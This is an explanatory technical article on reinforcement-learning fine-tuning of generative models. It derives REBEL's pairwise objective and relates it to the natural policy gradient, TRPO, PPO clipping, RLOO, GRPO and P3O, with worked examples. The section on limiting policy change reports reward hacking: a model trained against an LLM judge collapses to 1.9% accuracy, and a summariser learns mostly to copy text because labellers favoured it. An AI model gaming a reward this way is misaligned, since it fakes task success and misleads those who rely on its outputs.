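# Policy optimisation from paired completions and its relation to the natural policy gradient

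## The basic problem: raise reward while limiting change

Policy optimisation from paired completions trains generative models, which produce text, images and other content on request. The trainer draws two outputs for the same request, scores both, and adjusts the model until the shift in their relative probability matches the difference in their scores. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a complete training algorithm. It also shows that one step of a standard solver for this fitting problem yields the natural policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method from 2001 that corrects the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter change alters the model's outputs.

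These methods start from the problem of making a model's outputs score higher without changing the model too much. The exact solution is a one-line formula, but it can't be computed for text or images because it contains a sum over every possible output. Comparing outputs in pairs removes that sum.

### Prompts, completions and policies

A prompt x is the model's input, such as a question, a Reddit post to summarise, or a caption for a picture. A completion y is one whole output for that prompt. A generative model assigns a probability to every possible completion and answers by drawing one at random from that distribution. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward, call this distribution a policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of completion y given prompt x.

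Language models build a completion out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of the whole completion is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 make a completion with probability 0.2 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61. Logarithms are easier to work with because long completions have tiny probabilities. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give a probability below 10⁻³⁰. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that one ordinary pass through the network computes this sum, and that the trainer can differentiate it with respect to the model's parameters.

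Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of actions in environments that respond partly at random. Text generation is simpler because each new state is just the previous text plus the token the model picked. The tokens alone determine what happens, so a trainer can treat the whole completion as a single action. Gao and colleagues use this formulation, known as a contextual bandit, in which the policy is given a context (the prompt), chooses one action, or "arm" (the completion), and receives one reward. The difficulty is that the number of possible completions grows exponentially with their length.

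### Where the reward comes from

A reward function r(x,y) gives each completion a number. It may be a rule, such as a check that the final answer to a sum is right, or a formula that counts words shared with a reference text. Neither helps much in judging whether a summary is good. For such cases, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) fitted a neural network, the reward model, to people's choices among several completions. It used choices because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

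The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers y to y' at

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two completions with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward completion is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(x,preferred) − r(x,rejected)) over the collected comparisons.

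This formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every completion to one prompt, and a different amount for the next prompt, would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call reward functions that differ only in this way equivalent, and prove that they also lead to the same optimal policy in the problem below. The Bradley-Terry model does make a stronger assumption, that each completion has one score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

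A learned reward is also only as good as the human judgements used to train it. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 human comparisons, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. But the summariser had mostly learned to copy, taking 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles whole from the source. Looking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy, and the researchers suspected that their labellers had relied on this method.

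### Why limit the change at all

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a trainer maximised only expected reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring completion, or share it among several if they tied. The model would then lose the variety that made it a generative model, even if the reward were flawless.

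The other reason to limit change is that reward models make errors. A reward model is reliable on completions like those it learned from, and a policy that drifts far from them can find bad completions that score well, a failure known as reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics problems, with a second language model as judge. Accuracy began at 37.5%. It fell to 1.9% without any restraint on change and rose to 55.5% with a penalty on change. The penalty helped a model a third of that size much less, with accuracy averaging 24.2% with the penalty and 20.7% without it over three runs.

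The case for limiting change is strongest where the reward is itself a model. When the same researchers replaced the judge with a rule that checks the answer, the penalty stopped helping. The larger model reached 72.4% with it and 72.9% without, and the smaller one 44.2% with it and 52.1% without. Several developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards. Penalising large gradients is another possible restraint, and Ackermann and colleagues got better results with it in all four settings.

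The standard measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_t, it is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) over completions drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It suits language models because a trainer can estimate it from the log-probabilities of sampled tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

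### The penalised problem and its exact solution

Write π_t for the model after t rounds of training. The next round looks for the policy π that maximises

(expected reward under π) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_t),

averaged over prompts. The step size η fixes how strongly reward counts against the penalty. A large η permits a large change. Many papers on language models write the penalty weight as β, which equals 1/η. Some older algorithms instead cap the divergence at a set value, and *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) notes of one of them, relative entropy policy search, that the difference amounts to a change of step size.

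The solution takes a few lines of algebra, here for one prompt. Since both terms are averages over completions drawn from π, the objective is the average under π of

r(x,y) − (1/η) ln(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)).

Writing r as (1/η) ln exp(η r) brings everything under one logarithm, and the expression becomes

−(1/η) ln( π(y|x) / [π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y))] ).

The quantity in square brackets is nearly a policy. It is never negative, but its sum over completions need not be one. Call that sum the normaliser,

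Z(x) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)),

and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)) / Z(x).

In terms of this distribution, the objective equals (1/η) × [ln Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1})]. ln Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π_{t+1} and positive otherwise, so π_{t+1} is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) both give versions of this proof.

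This update is called a mirror descent step. Mirror descent is a family of optimisation methods that replace straight-line distance with a divergence derived from a convex function. *Policy as Data* (2026) explains the case used here, in which the convex function is negative entropy. The divergence is then the KL divergence, and the update multiplies probabilities, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would add to them. Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the old policy as the prior and exp(η r) as the evidence.

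*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, points out that multiplication leaves a completion at probability zero if the reference policy gives it zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a good completion may start with a probability so small that no realistic multiplier makes it likely.

### Three completions, worked through

Take one prompt with only three possible completions, A, B and C, and set η = 1.

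| Completion | Probability before | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.471 | +0.857 |

The products add up to Z = 3.137, and dividing each by Z gives the new probabilities. The last column shows the log-ratio, ln(π_{t+1}/π_t), which is the change in a completion's log-probability. Expected reward rises from 0.90 to about 1.38, and the KL divergence is 0.23, so the objective is about 1.14. Leaving the policy unchanged would give an objective of 0.90. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, for an objective of 0.39.

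Completion A's probability falls even though its reward of 1 is above the old average of 0.90. A completion gains probability only if its reward exceeds (1/η) ln Z, which is 1.143 here. C's large multiplier raises this threshold above the average reward. At η = 0.1 the threshold drops to about 0.92 and A gains slightly, but expected reward reaches only 0.95. At η = 5, C takes 98% of the probability.

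A completion's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt. Here the advantages are 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) uses advantages in place of rewards in the exact step. The result is identical, because subtracting 0.90 from every reward scales all three products and Z by the same factor.

### The normaliser, and how a pair removes it

Taking logarithms of the exact step and solving for the reward gives

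r(x,y) = (1/η) × ln(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) + (1/η) × ln Z(x).

For completion C, this gives 0.857 + 1.143 = 2. A policy that satisfies the equation for every completion is the exact solution, so one could, in principle, train a network until it does. The log-ratio comes from the network and r from the reward function, so the only remaining unknown is Z(x).

With three completions, Z is a sum of three terms. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their shortest task required continuations of 24 tokens, so the sum would have more than 10¹¹² terms. For colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels per colour channel, the number of possible images has more than 29,000 digits. Ziegler and colleagues approximated the optimal policy for a simple sentiment reward by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(η r). This required too much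 computation at larger divergences, because the completions that dominate the sum are then ones that the starting model almost never produces.

Z(x) depends on the prompt and on the old policy, however, and not on any particular completion. Write the equation for two completions y and y' to the same prompt, subtract one from the other, and it disappears:

r(x,y) − r(x,y') = (1/η) × [ln(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − ln(π_{t+1}(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x))].

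For C and B, the log-ratios differ by 0.857 + 1.143 = 2, which equals their reward gap. A trainer can look up or compute every term left in the equation. The two completions must share a prompt, since otherwise a difference between two unknown normalisers remains.

The subtraction loses no information. Gao and colleagues show that if the equation holds for every pair, each log-ratio must equal η r(x,y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because probabilities sum to one, that term must be −ln Z(x). Any arbitrary offset in a learned reward model cancels in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation to train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and REBEL uses it to fit the policy directly to reward gaps.

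### Where the completions come from

Data are on-policy if the current policy produced them and off-policy if another policy did, such as an older copy of the model. Offline data are all collected before training begins. In REBEL, the first completion of each pair comes from π_t and the second from a base distribution μ, which may be π_t itself or a fixed dataset.

The pair equation holds for all completions, so its exact solution does not depend on where the completions come from. The source matters in practice because a real network satisfies the equation only approximately, and mostly on completions that resemble its training data. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar effect when collecting comparisons for their reward model. With 60,000 labels, people preferred summaries from the policy whose reward model had kept receiving fresh samples to those from the offline version for 64% of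 Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. For the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 offline labels worked as well as 5,000 fresh ones.

### Staying close to the start or to the last step

The derivation works for any reference policy. One common choice is π_0, the starting model, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as typically a frozen snapshot from just before reinforcement learning. Another is π_t, the latest iterate, as in REBEL.

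A penalty towards π_0 limits how far the policy can move in total, whereas a penalty towards π_t limits only each step, so the policy can keep moving. In the three-completion example with η = 1, the optimum under the π_0 penalty stays at an expected reward of 1.38 however long training goes on. Under the π_t penalty, a second exact step from that optimum moves the probabilities to 0.248, 0.020 and 0.732 and raises the expected reward to 1.71. Further steps bring the probability of C closer to 1. Two steps at η = 1 give exactly the same policy as one step from π_0 at η = 2. Ackermann and colleagues derive the general rule that resetting the reference i times gives the same optimum as a penalty towards π_0 with 1/i of the weight.

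Their results did not follow the rule. On Reddit summaries, periodic resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and none of the weaker fixed penalties towards π_0 that they tried matched this. Two of the other three models also improved, while the third fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. The rule assumes that every step reaches its exact optimum, but gradient training of a large network only approaches it. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to continuing to train after the reward has levelled off, before each reset, which they argue moves the parameters into flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

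## The natural policy gradient and PPO

Computing the exact step requires a sum over every possible completion. Gradient methods avoid that sum by making many small changes to the model's parameters, each based on a limited number of sampled completions. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The natural policy gradient (NPG) corrects REINFORCE's direction so that it approximates the exact step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is designed to have a similar effect with an amount of computation that is practical for large networks.

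### REINFORCE and its baseline

Write θ for the model's parameters and J(θ) for its expected reward. For one prompt, J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x,y), and differentiating it directly leaves another sum over all completions. Shen and colleagues set out the standard solution, which uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ln π to turn the sum back into an average over the policy's own completions:

g = ∇J(θ) = E[ r(x,y) ∇ln π_θ(y|x) ], with y drawn from π_θ.

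A trainer can estimate this by sampling a few completions, scoring them and averaging. Each completion contributes a term that raises its own log-probability in proportion to its reward.

The gradient estimate is noisy. If all rewards lie between 100 and 102, the estimate strongly favours raising the probability of every sampled completion, and the randomness of sampling outweighs the small differences in reward. Subtracting a baseline, such as the policy's average reward on that prompt, reduces the noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the average of ∇ln π over the policy's completions is Σ_y ∇π = ∇1 = 0. Using the average reward as the baseline replaces the reward in the estimate with the advantage.

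### Equal steps in parameters are not equal steps in distribution

REINFORCE moves the parameters by a step size times g. Moves of the same length can change the policy by very different amounts. Suppose a policy chooses between two completions and gives the first a probability of σ(θ), where θ is a single number. Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a KL divergence of 0.11. Moving θ from 5 to 6 raises it from 0.993 to 0.998, a divergence of only 0.0018. Both moves have length 1, but the first changes the policy about 60 times as much, as measured by KL divergence.

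The size of an ordinary gradient update also depends on the parameter's units. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, objected that the update rule is dimensionally inconsistent, because it adds a gradient, which has units of one over the parameter, to the parameter itself. If a programmer stores θ/10 in place of θ, the gradient becomes ten times larger, and each unit of change in the stored value changes θ by ten units. The same step size then moves θ a hundred times as far.

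### Deriving the natural policy gradient

The cure is to measure steps by how much they change the policy. Take the penalised problem again, expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the latest iterate π_t, and write Δ = θ − θ_t for the change in parameters. For a small Δ,

expected reward ≈ J(θ_t) + gᵀΔ, and

KL(π_θ ‖ π_t) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

The divergence has no linear term because it is zero at Δ = 0 and never negative, so its slope there must be zero. F is the Fisher information matrix,

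F = E[ ∇ln π_t(y|x) ∇ln π_t(y|x)ᵀ ],

and ΔᵀFΔ is the average squared change in log-probability that Δ produces. The problem is now to maximise gᵀΔ − (1/2η) ΔᵀFΔ. Setting the derivative to zero gives FΔ = ηg, and so

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η F⁺g.

F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists. The formula uses it because some parameter changes leave the policy unchanged, and F cannot be inverted along those directions. Gao and colleagues omit the factor ½ from their expansion of the KL divergence. Their expansion as printed would halve the step, but the update they give is the one above.

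*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the resulting direction does not depend on how the policy is parameterised, which solves the problem of units. Kakade also proved that F⁻¹g is the weight vector w for which w·∇ln π best predicts, in the least-squares sense, the reward of a completion drawn from the policy.

REBEL also solves a regression, which fits differences in log-ratio to reward gaps. Gao and colleagues show that one step of the Gauss-Newton method, a standard solver for least-squares problems, turns this regression into NPG. The method replaces each log-ratio with its linear approximation, Δ·∇ln π_t(y|x), and solves the resulting linear regression for Δ. If both completions of each pair come from π_t, the solution satisfies 2FΔ = 2ηg, which is the NPG equation again.

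Kakade tested the natural gradient on small problems. In one, an agent received a reward of 1 per step for staying in one state or 2 for staying in another, and both methods used exact gradients, without sampling noise. The ordinary gradient improved faster at first, but the agent learned to stay in the lower-reward state. Visits to the higher-reward state fell to about one in ten million, and learning there almost stopped. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. It also did far better than the ordinary gradient on Tetris, though in a smaller version of the game the ordinary gradient eventually caught up.

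### For a table of probabilities, NPG is the exact step

Suppose the policy stores one logit for each completion and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The ordinary gradient g then has an entry for each completion equal to its probability times its advantage, π(y)A(y). The Fisher matrix F is diag(π) − ππᵀ. Multiplying F by the vector of advantages A gives π(y)A(y) − π(y) × (average advantage), which equals π(y)A(y) because the average advantage is zero. So Δ = ηA solves FΔ = ηg. The pseudo-inverse solution may differ from ηA by the same constant in every logit, which does not change the policy. Raising each logit by ηA(y) multiplies each probability by exp(ηA(y)) before rescaling, which is the mirror descent step. The two approximations in the derivation therefore cause no error here.

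The three-completion example, with η = 1 and an ordinary gradient step of size 1, shows the difference:

| Completion | Before | Advantage | Logit change, ordinary gradient | After ordinary step | Logit change, NPG | After NPG step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 | 0.524 | +0.1 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.27 | 0.228 | −0.9 | 0.096 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.22 | 0.248 | +1.1 | 0.471 |

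Expected reward rises from 0.90 to 1.02 after the ordinary gradient step and to 1.38 after the NPG step. The NPG step lowers A's probability because C's multiplier of 3.00 raises the average multiplier to 1.28, above A's 1.11. The ordinary step scales C's update down by C's probability of 0.2, so C's multiplier is only 1.25 and the average is 1.004. A's multiplier of 1.05 exceeds that average, so A's probability rises.

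Much of this gap comes from the step size. An ordinary step of size 5 also lowers A's probability, to 0.486, and reaches 1.13 on the penalised objective, compared with 1.14 for the exact step. But no single step size suits every completion. If C started at 0.001, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.399, an ordinary step of size 1 would slightly lower C's probability, even though C has the highest reward. The exact step would multiply C's probability by 3.6.

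NPG's updates are noisy, however, when a trainer has only samples. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, show that the sampled version for a softmax table divides each reward by the completion's probability. Drawing C once, with reward 2 and probability 0.2, contributes 2/0.2 = 10 to its logit, and rarer completions produce far larger jumps.

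### The cost of the Fisher matrix, and TRPO

A neural network has no separate logit for each whole completion. Its parameters affect all completions at once, so the trainer has to work with F itself. F has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, which take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. According to *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (Huo, Dash and colleagues, 2026), the computation needed for straightforward inversion grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which is 10²⁷ for this model, and F changes at every update.

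*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, made the idea workable for neural networks of moderate size. It replaces the KL penalty with a cap δ on the divergence, which sets a "trust region" around the old policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the steps. TRPO solves Fv = g approximately with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of F with a vector, so it never forms F itself. It then scales the step to √(2δ/(vᵀFv)), the length at which ½ΔᵀFΔ equals δ. Because this quadratic estimate of the divergence can be inaccurate, a line search shortens the step until the measured divergence is within the cap. This check at every update is the main difference from NPG with a fixed step size.

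The conjugate gradient loop requires several extra forward and backward passes through the network for each update. Gao and colleagues consider both this method and explicit computation of the inverse Fisher matrix too computationally demanding for modern generative models.

### PPO's objective

PPO drops F altogether. Language-model trainers apply it token by token. For each sampled token, let ρ be the ratio of its probability under the policy in training to its probability under the older copy that produced the text, and let A be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

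min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. A common value of ε is 0.2.

When the advantage is positive, the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1.2, then stays flat. When the advantage is negative, the objective rises as ρ falls to 0.8, then stays flat. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clipping "removes the incentive" to move the ratio outside this interval. Clipping lets a trainer reuse one batch of completions for several gradient steps. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, so the first step is the ordinary policy gradient.

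The minimum matters when a ratio has moved the wrong way. If the ratio ρ for a token with a positive advantage A has dropped to 0.7, the unclipped term 0.7A is the smaller one, and its gradient increases the token's probability. Gao and colleagues write PPO's objective without the minimum, which would make the gradient zero at 0.7 and leave the drop uncorrected.

### The critic and its memory cost

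Human preferences usually give one reward for a whole completion, but PPO needs an advantage for each token. A second network, the critic, supplies it by predicting the final reward from the text so far. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a token, that token gets an advantage of 0.3 under the simplest estimate. This estimate has little noise, but the critic's errors bias it. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the final reward instead avoids this bias but is noisier. PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation, which blends the two estimates with an adjustable weight λ. Trainers often also subtract a KL penalty from the reward at each token to keep the policy close to the starting model π_0.

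Gao and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model. At 8 billion parameters each and two bytes per parameter, the weights take 64 gigabytes, not counting gradients or optimiser state. The total can be lower in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that in many systems the critic is only a small output layer attached to the policy.

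### Does clipping limit the change?

Gao and colleagues argue that clipping does not keep the new policy close to the old one and that it applies the same fixed range to every sample. The three-completion example supports both criticisms. If each completion is a single token and ε = 0.2, the clipped objective reaches its maximum at any policy with A at 0.60 or more, B at 0.24 or less, and C at 0.24 or more. The policies (0.60, 0.16, 0.24) and (0.60, 0, 0.40) both reach this maximum, although their KL divergences from the old policy are 0.05 and 0.39. The objective also stops increasing once A and C reach 1.2 times their old probabilities, despite their different advantages of 0.1 and 1.1, whereas the exact step multiplies C's probability by 2.36.

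In practice, gradient ascent slows in the flat region, so it rarely moves far across it. But a zero gradient does not pull a token's probability back, and updates for other tokens can push it further because they share the same parameters. The optimiser can also overshoot. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which momentum built up by the AdamW optimiser kept driving updates after clipping had set the gradient to zero. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2020 as the source of the finding that clipping does not bound the divergence.

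Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* why large vocabularies make this problem worse. Total variation, another measure of distance between distributions, equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO estimates this average from one sampled token, so the estimate is very noisy. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip it, although 0.19 has moved. With all other tokens lumped together, the KL divergence is about 0.04 in the first case and 0.43 in the second.

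In their experiments, this slowed learning. When they lifted both clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned mathematics substantially faster. They then replaced the ratio test with a direct estimate of the divergence. In five larger configurations, this method trained faster than a clipped baseline and stayed stable, while the baseline became unstable or collapsed in at least one. Other researchers have kept clipping but changed its limits. *BandPO* (2026), for example, uses a cap on the divergence and each token's probability to derive a separate clipping interval for that token.

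### The case for PPO

PPO has a strong record even though it does not enforce the limit that inspired it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it the standard optimiser for learning from human feedback, and *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as a default baseline for language models. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the explanation that PPO succeeds because its gradients carry enough signal, it comes with other stabilising techniques, and stochastic gradient ascent is generally robust in deep learning. The KL penalty towards π_0 also helps restrain the policy where clipping fails to.

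Qi and colleagues' results are also a reason not to simply remove the clip. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Two methods with no trust region collapsed, despite a very small learning rate. The harmful updates, at most 0.5% of the total, came from completions with negative advantages, and each cut a sampled token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates prevented the collapse. PPO's usual lower limit on the ratio blocks them too, since a fall of that size always leaves the ratio below 0.5. The evidence therefore supports the complaint that ratio clipping is crude, but not Gao and colleagues' broader suggestion that fine-tuning can do without clipping once it has a KL penalty. Qi and colleagues did not test a KL penalty without clipping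 in these runs.

### Replacing the critic with other completions

A critic is expensive to train for language models, and its estimates are often noisy. Since a trainer can draw several completions to the same prompt, their rewards can provide the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws G completions and compares each with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − (1/(G−1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

RLOO leaves each completion's own reward out of its baseline, so the baseline is independent of that completion and the expected gradient remains correct. For four completions with rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 1, the advantages are 0, −1.33, 1.33 and 0. RLOO does not need a critic, and its basic form also omits PPO's clipping.

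With only two completions, the RLOO gradient becomes

½ (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) × (∇ln π(y|x) − ∇ln π(y'|x)).

The reward gap sets the size of the update that raises the log-probability of the better completion relative to the worse one. RLOO therefore already uses reward gaps, but it has no target for how far the log-probabilities should move, whereas the pair equation provides one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped objective and uses the average reward of the whole group as its baseline. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives the advantage as r_i minus that average. For the same four rewards, the advantages are 0, −1, 1 and 0, which are RLOO's multiplied by (G−1)/G, a constant factor that only rescales the step. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the weight of one prompt relative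 to another. GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage, whereas PPO uses a critic to try to estimate which tokens earned the reward.

### Recent approximations to NPG

Some recent work returns to the Fisher matrix and aims to use it with less computation. *ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) estimates how much a step along each completion's log-probability gradient would change the policy, as measured by F, and divides the gradient by that amount before multiplying by the advantage. Completions whose gradients would change the policy more therefore get smaller steps. The method needs neither an old copy of the policy nor several passes over the same batch, and it does the calculation layer by layer during the normal backward pass.

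This simple version changes the length of each completion's contribution but not its direction, so it captures only part of what F⁺ does. A second version accounts for overlap between the completions' gradients by inverting a matrix with one row per completion in the batch, which is far smaller than a matrix with one row per parameter.

Abrahamsen tested ISOPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. After 50 steps, dividing by the Fisher-based length raised the validation score and reduced the KL divergence from the starting policy. Dividing by the ordinary length of the gradient raised the score but did not reduce the divergence, which suggests that the reduction came from using the Fisher-based length. The evidence is thin because each method had only two or three runs, and one of the main comparisons plots the best run of each.

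Huo and colleagues approximate F by a single sample's gradient v times its transpose, plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. The Sherman-Morrison formula then gives the inverse with computation proportional to the number of parameters. If the policy gradient comes from the same sample, so that g = Av, multiplying it by this inverse gives Av/(λ + ‖v‖²). This too is the ordinary gradient with a different length. They report faster learning than the ordinary policy gradient, Adam and conjugate-gradient methods on classic control tasks and simulated robots, but they did not test language models.

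Wang and colleagues used NPG to study momentum, which updates parameters with a running average of past gradients. A coefficient β, conventionally 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. They proved that raising β speeds up NPG when gradients are exact, within a range that avoids overshooting. With sampled gradients and a fixed β, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate. The noise therefore hides the gain at small learning rates. Moving β closer to 1 as the learning rate falls preserves the gain.

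In simulations with ten possible answers, three of them correct, the average gain at the smallest learning rate was 0.05 times the noise for β = 0.9 and 3.8 times the noise for the adjusted β. The researchers then trained language models with GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, validation accuracy after 150 steps, averaged over three runs per setting, was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with β = 0.9 and 46.1% with β = 1 − 10⁻⁹. With β = 1 − 10⁻⁹, the update is nearly a plain average of all gradients since training began. The result agrees with the prediction from NPG but supports it only indirectly, because GRPO never computes the Fisher matrix.

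## Pairwise PPO and DPO: two earlier uses of paired completions

Two methods from 2023 make more use of paired completions than RLOO does. Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) adapts PPO by replacing the critic with the difference in reward between two completions. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also drops the reward model and fits the policy to people's choices between two completions.

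### Why a constant in the reward should not matter

Comparisons between completions determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so comparison data cannot distinguish two reward models that differ only by such constants. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, conclude that a training algorithm should make the same updates with either model, given the same prompts and completions, and they call this property invariance. The constants also make comparing rewards across prompts meaningless. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, adding 5 to every reward for the second prompt reverses their order without changing any predicted preference.

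PPO can break invariance because it measures each reward against the critic's prediction. Suppose two single-token completions earn rewards of 2 and 0, and the critic predicts 1. The advantages are +1 and −1. An equivalent reward model that scores every answer to this prompt 10 points higher gives rewards of 12 and 10. If the critic still predicts 1, the advantages are +11 and +9, and PPO's objective favours raising the probability of both completions. The advantages return to +1 and −1 only once the critic predicts 11. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO is not invariant when two runs start with the same critic.

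In longer completions, the constant also affects tokens unevenly. Under generalised advantage estimation without discounting, adding c to the final reward adds λᵏc to the advantage of the token k places before the last. With λ = 0.95 and c = 10, the last token's advantage rises by 10, but the advantage of the token 20 places earlier rises by only 3.6.

How much harm this does depends on how quickly the critic adapts. In the single-token case, a wrong constant, like any poor baseline, adds noise to the first step without changing the expected gradient. It can also change which later updates PPO clips, since clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. Trainers often subtract the batch's average advantage, which removes a constant common to all prompts but not constants that differ between prompts. RLOO and GRPO avoid the problem because they compare each completion with others for the same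 prompt.

### P3O's gradient and its two forms of clipping

P3O gets rid of the constant by writing the baseline as a second completion. For one prompt, the gradient of expected reward is Σ_y r(x,y) ∇π_θ(y|x). Subtracting the policy's average reward, which is itself a sum over completions y', gives

g = Σ_{y,y'} (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) π_θ(y'|x) ∇π_θ(y|x).

The trainer draws both completions from an older copy of the policy, π_old, and corrects for its age with the ratio ρ(y) = π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x). Averaging over the two orders of the pair then gives

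g = ½ E[ (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) ρ(y) ρ(y') (∇ln π_θ(y|x) − ∇ln π_θ(y'|x)) ].

The constant cancels in the reward gap, so P3O needs no critic. At the start of each batch, both ratios are 1 and the formula equals RLOO's gradient for two completions. P3O adds the ratios, which allow several steps on one batch, and clipping. Each ratio covers a whole completion, rather than a single token as in PPO, so it can grow quickly. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the completion's ratio reaches 2.7.

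Wu and colleagues tried two clipped objectives. The first treats the two completions separately. For y, it fixes the weight w = (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) ρ(y') at its current value, so that no gradient flows through it, and maximises

min( w ρ(y), w clip(ρ(y), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) ).

It does the same for y' with the roles reversed, and averages the two. The second objective clips the pair jointly. Let u = ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_θ(y'|x)), let u_old be its value under π_old, and fix W = (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) ρ(y) ρ(y'). The objective is

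min( W u, W clip(u, u_old − ε, u_old + ε) ).

With ε = 0.2, the joint objective becomes flat once the odds of the better completion over the worse one have risen by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. Joint and separate clipping differ when both probabilities move together. If each completion loses 30% of its probability, u is unchanged, so joint clipping still applies the full update. Separate clipping stops lowering the worse completion's probability and only raises the better one's.

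P3O also subtracts from each completion's reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_0.

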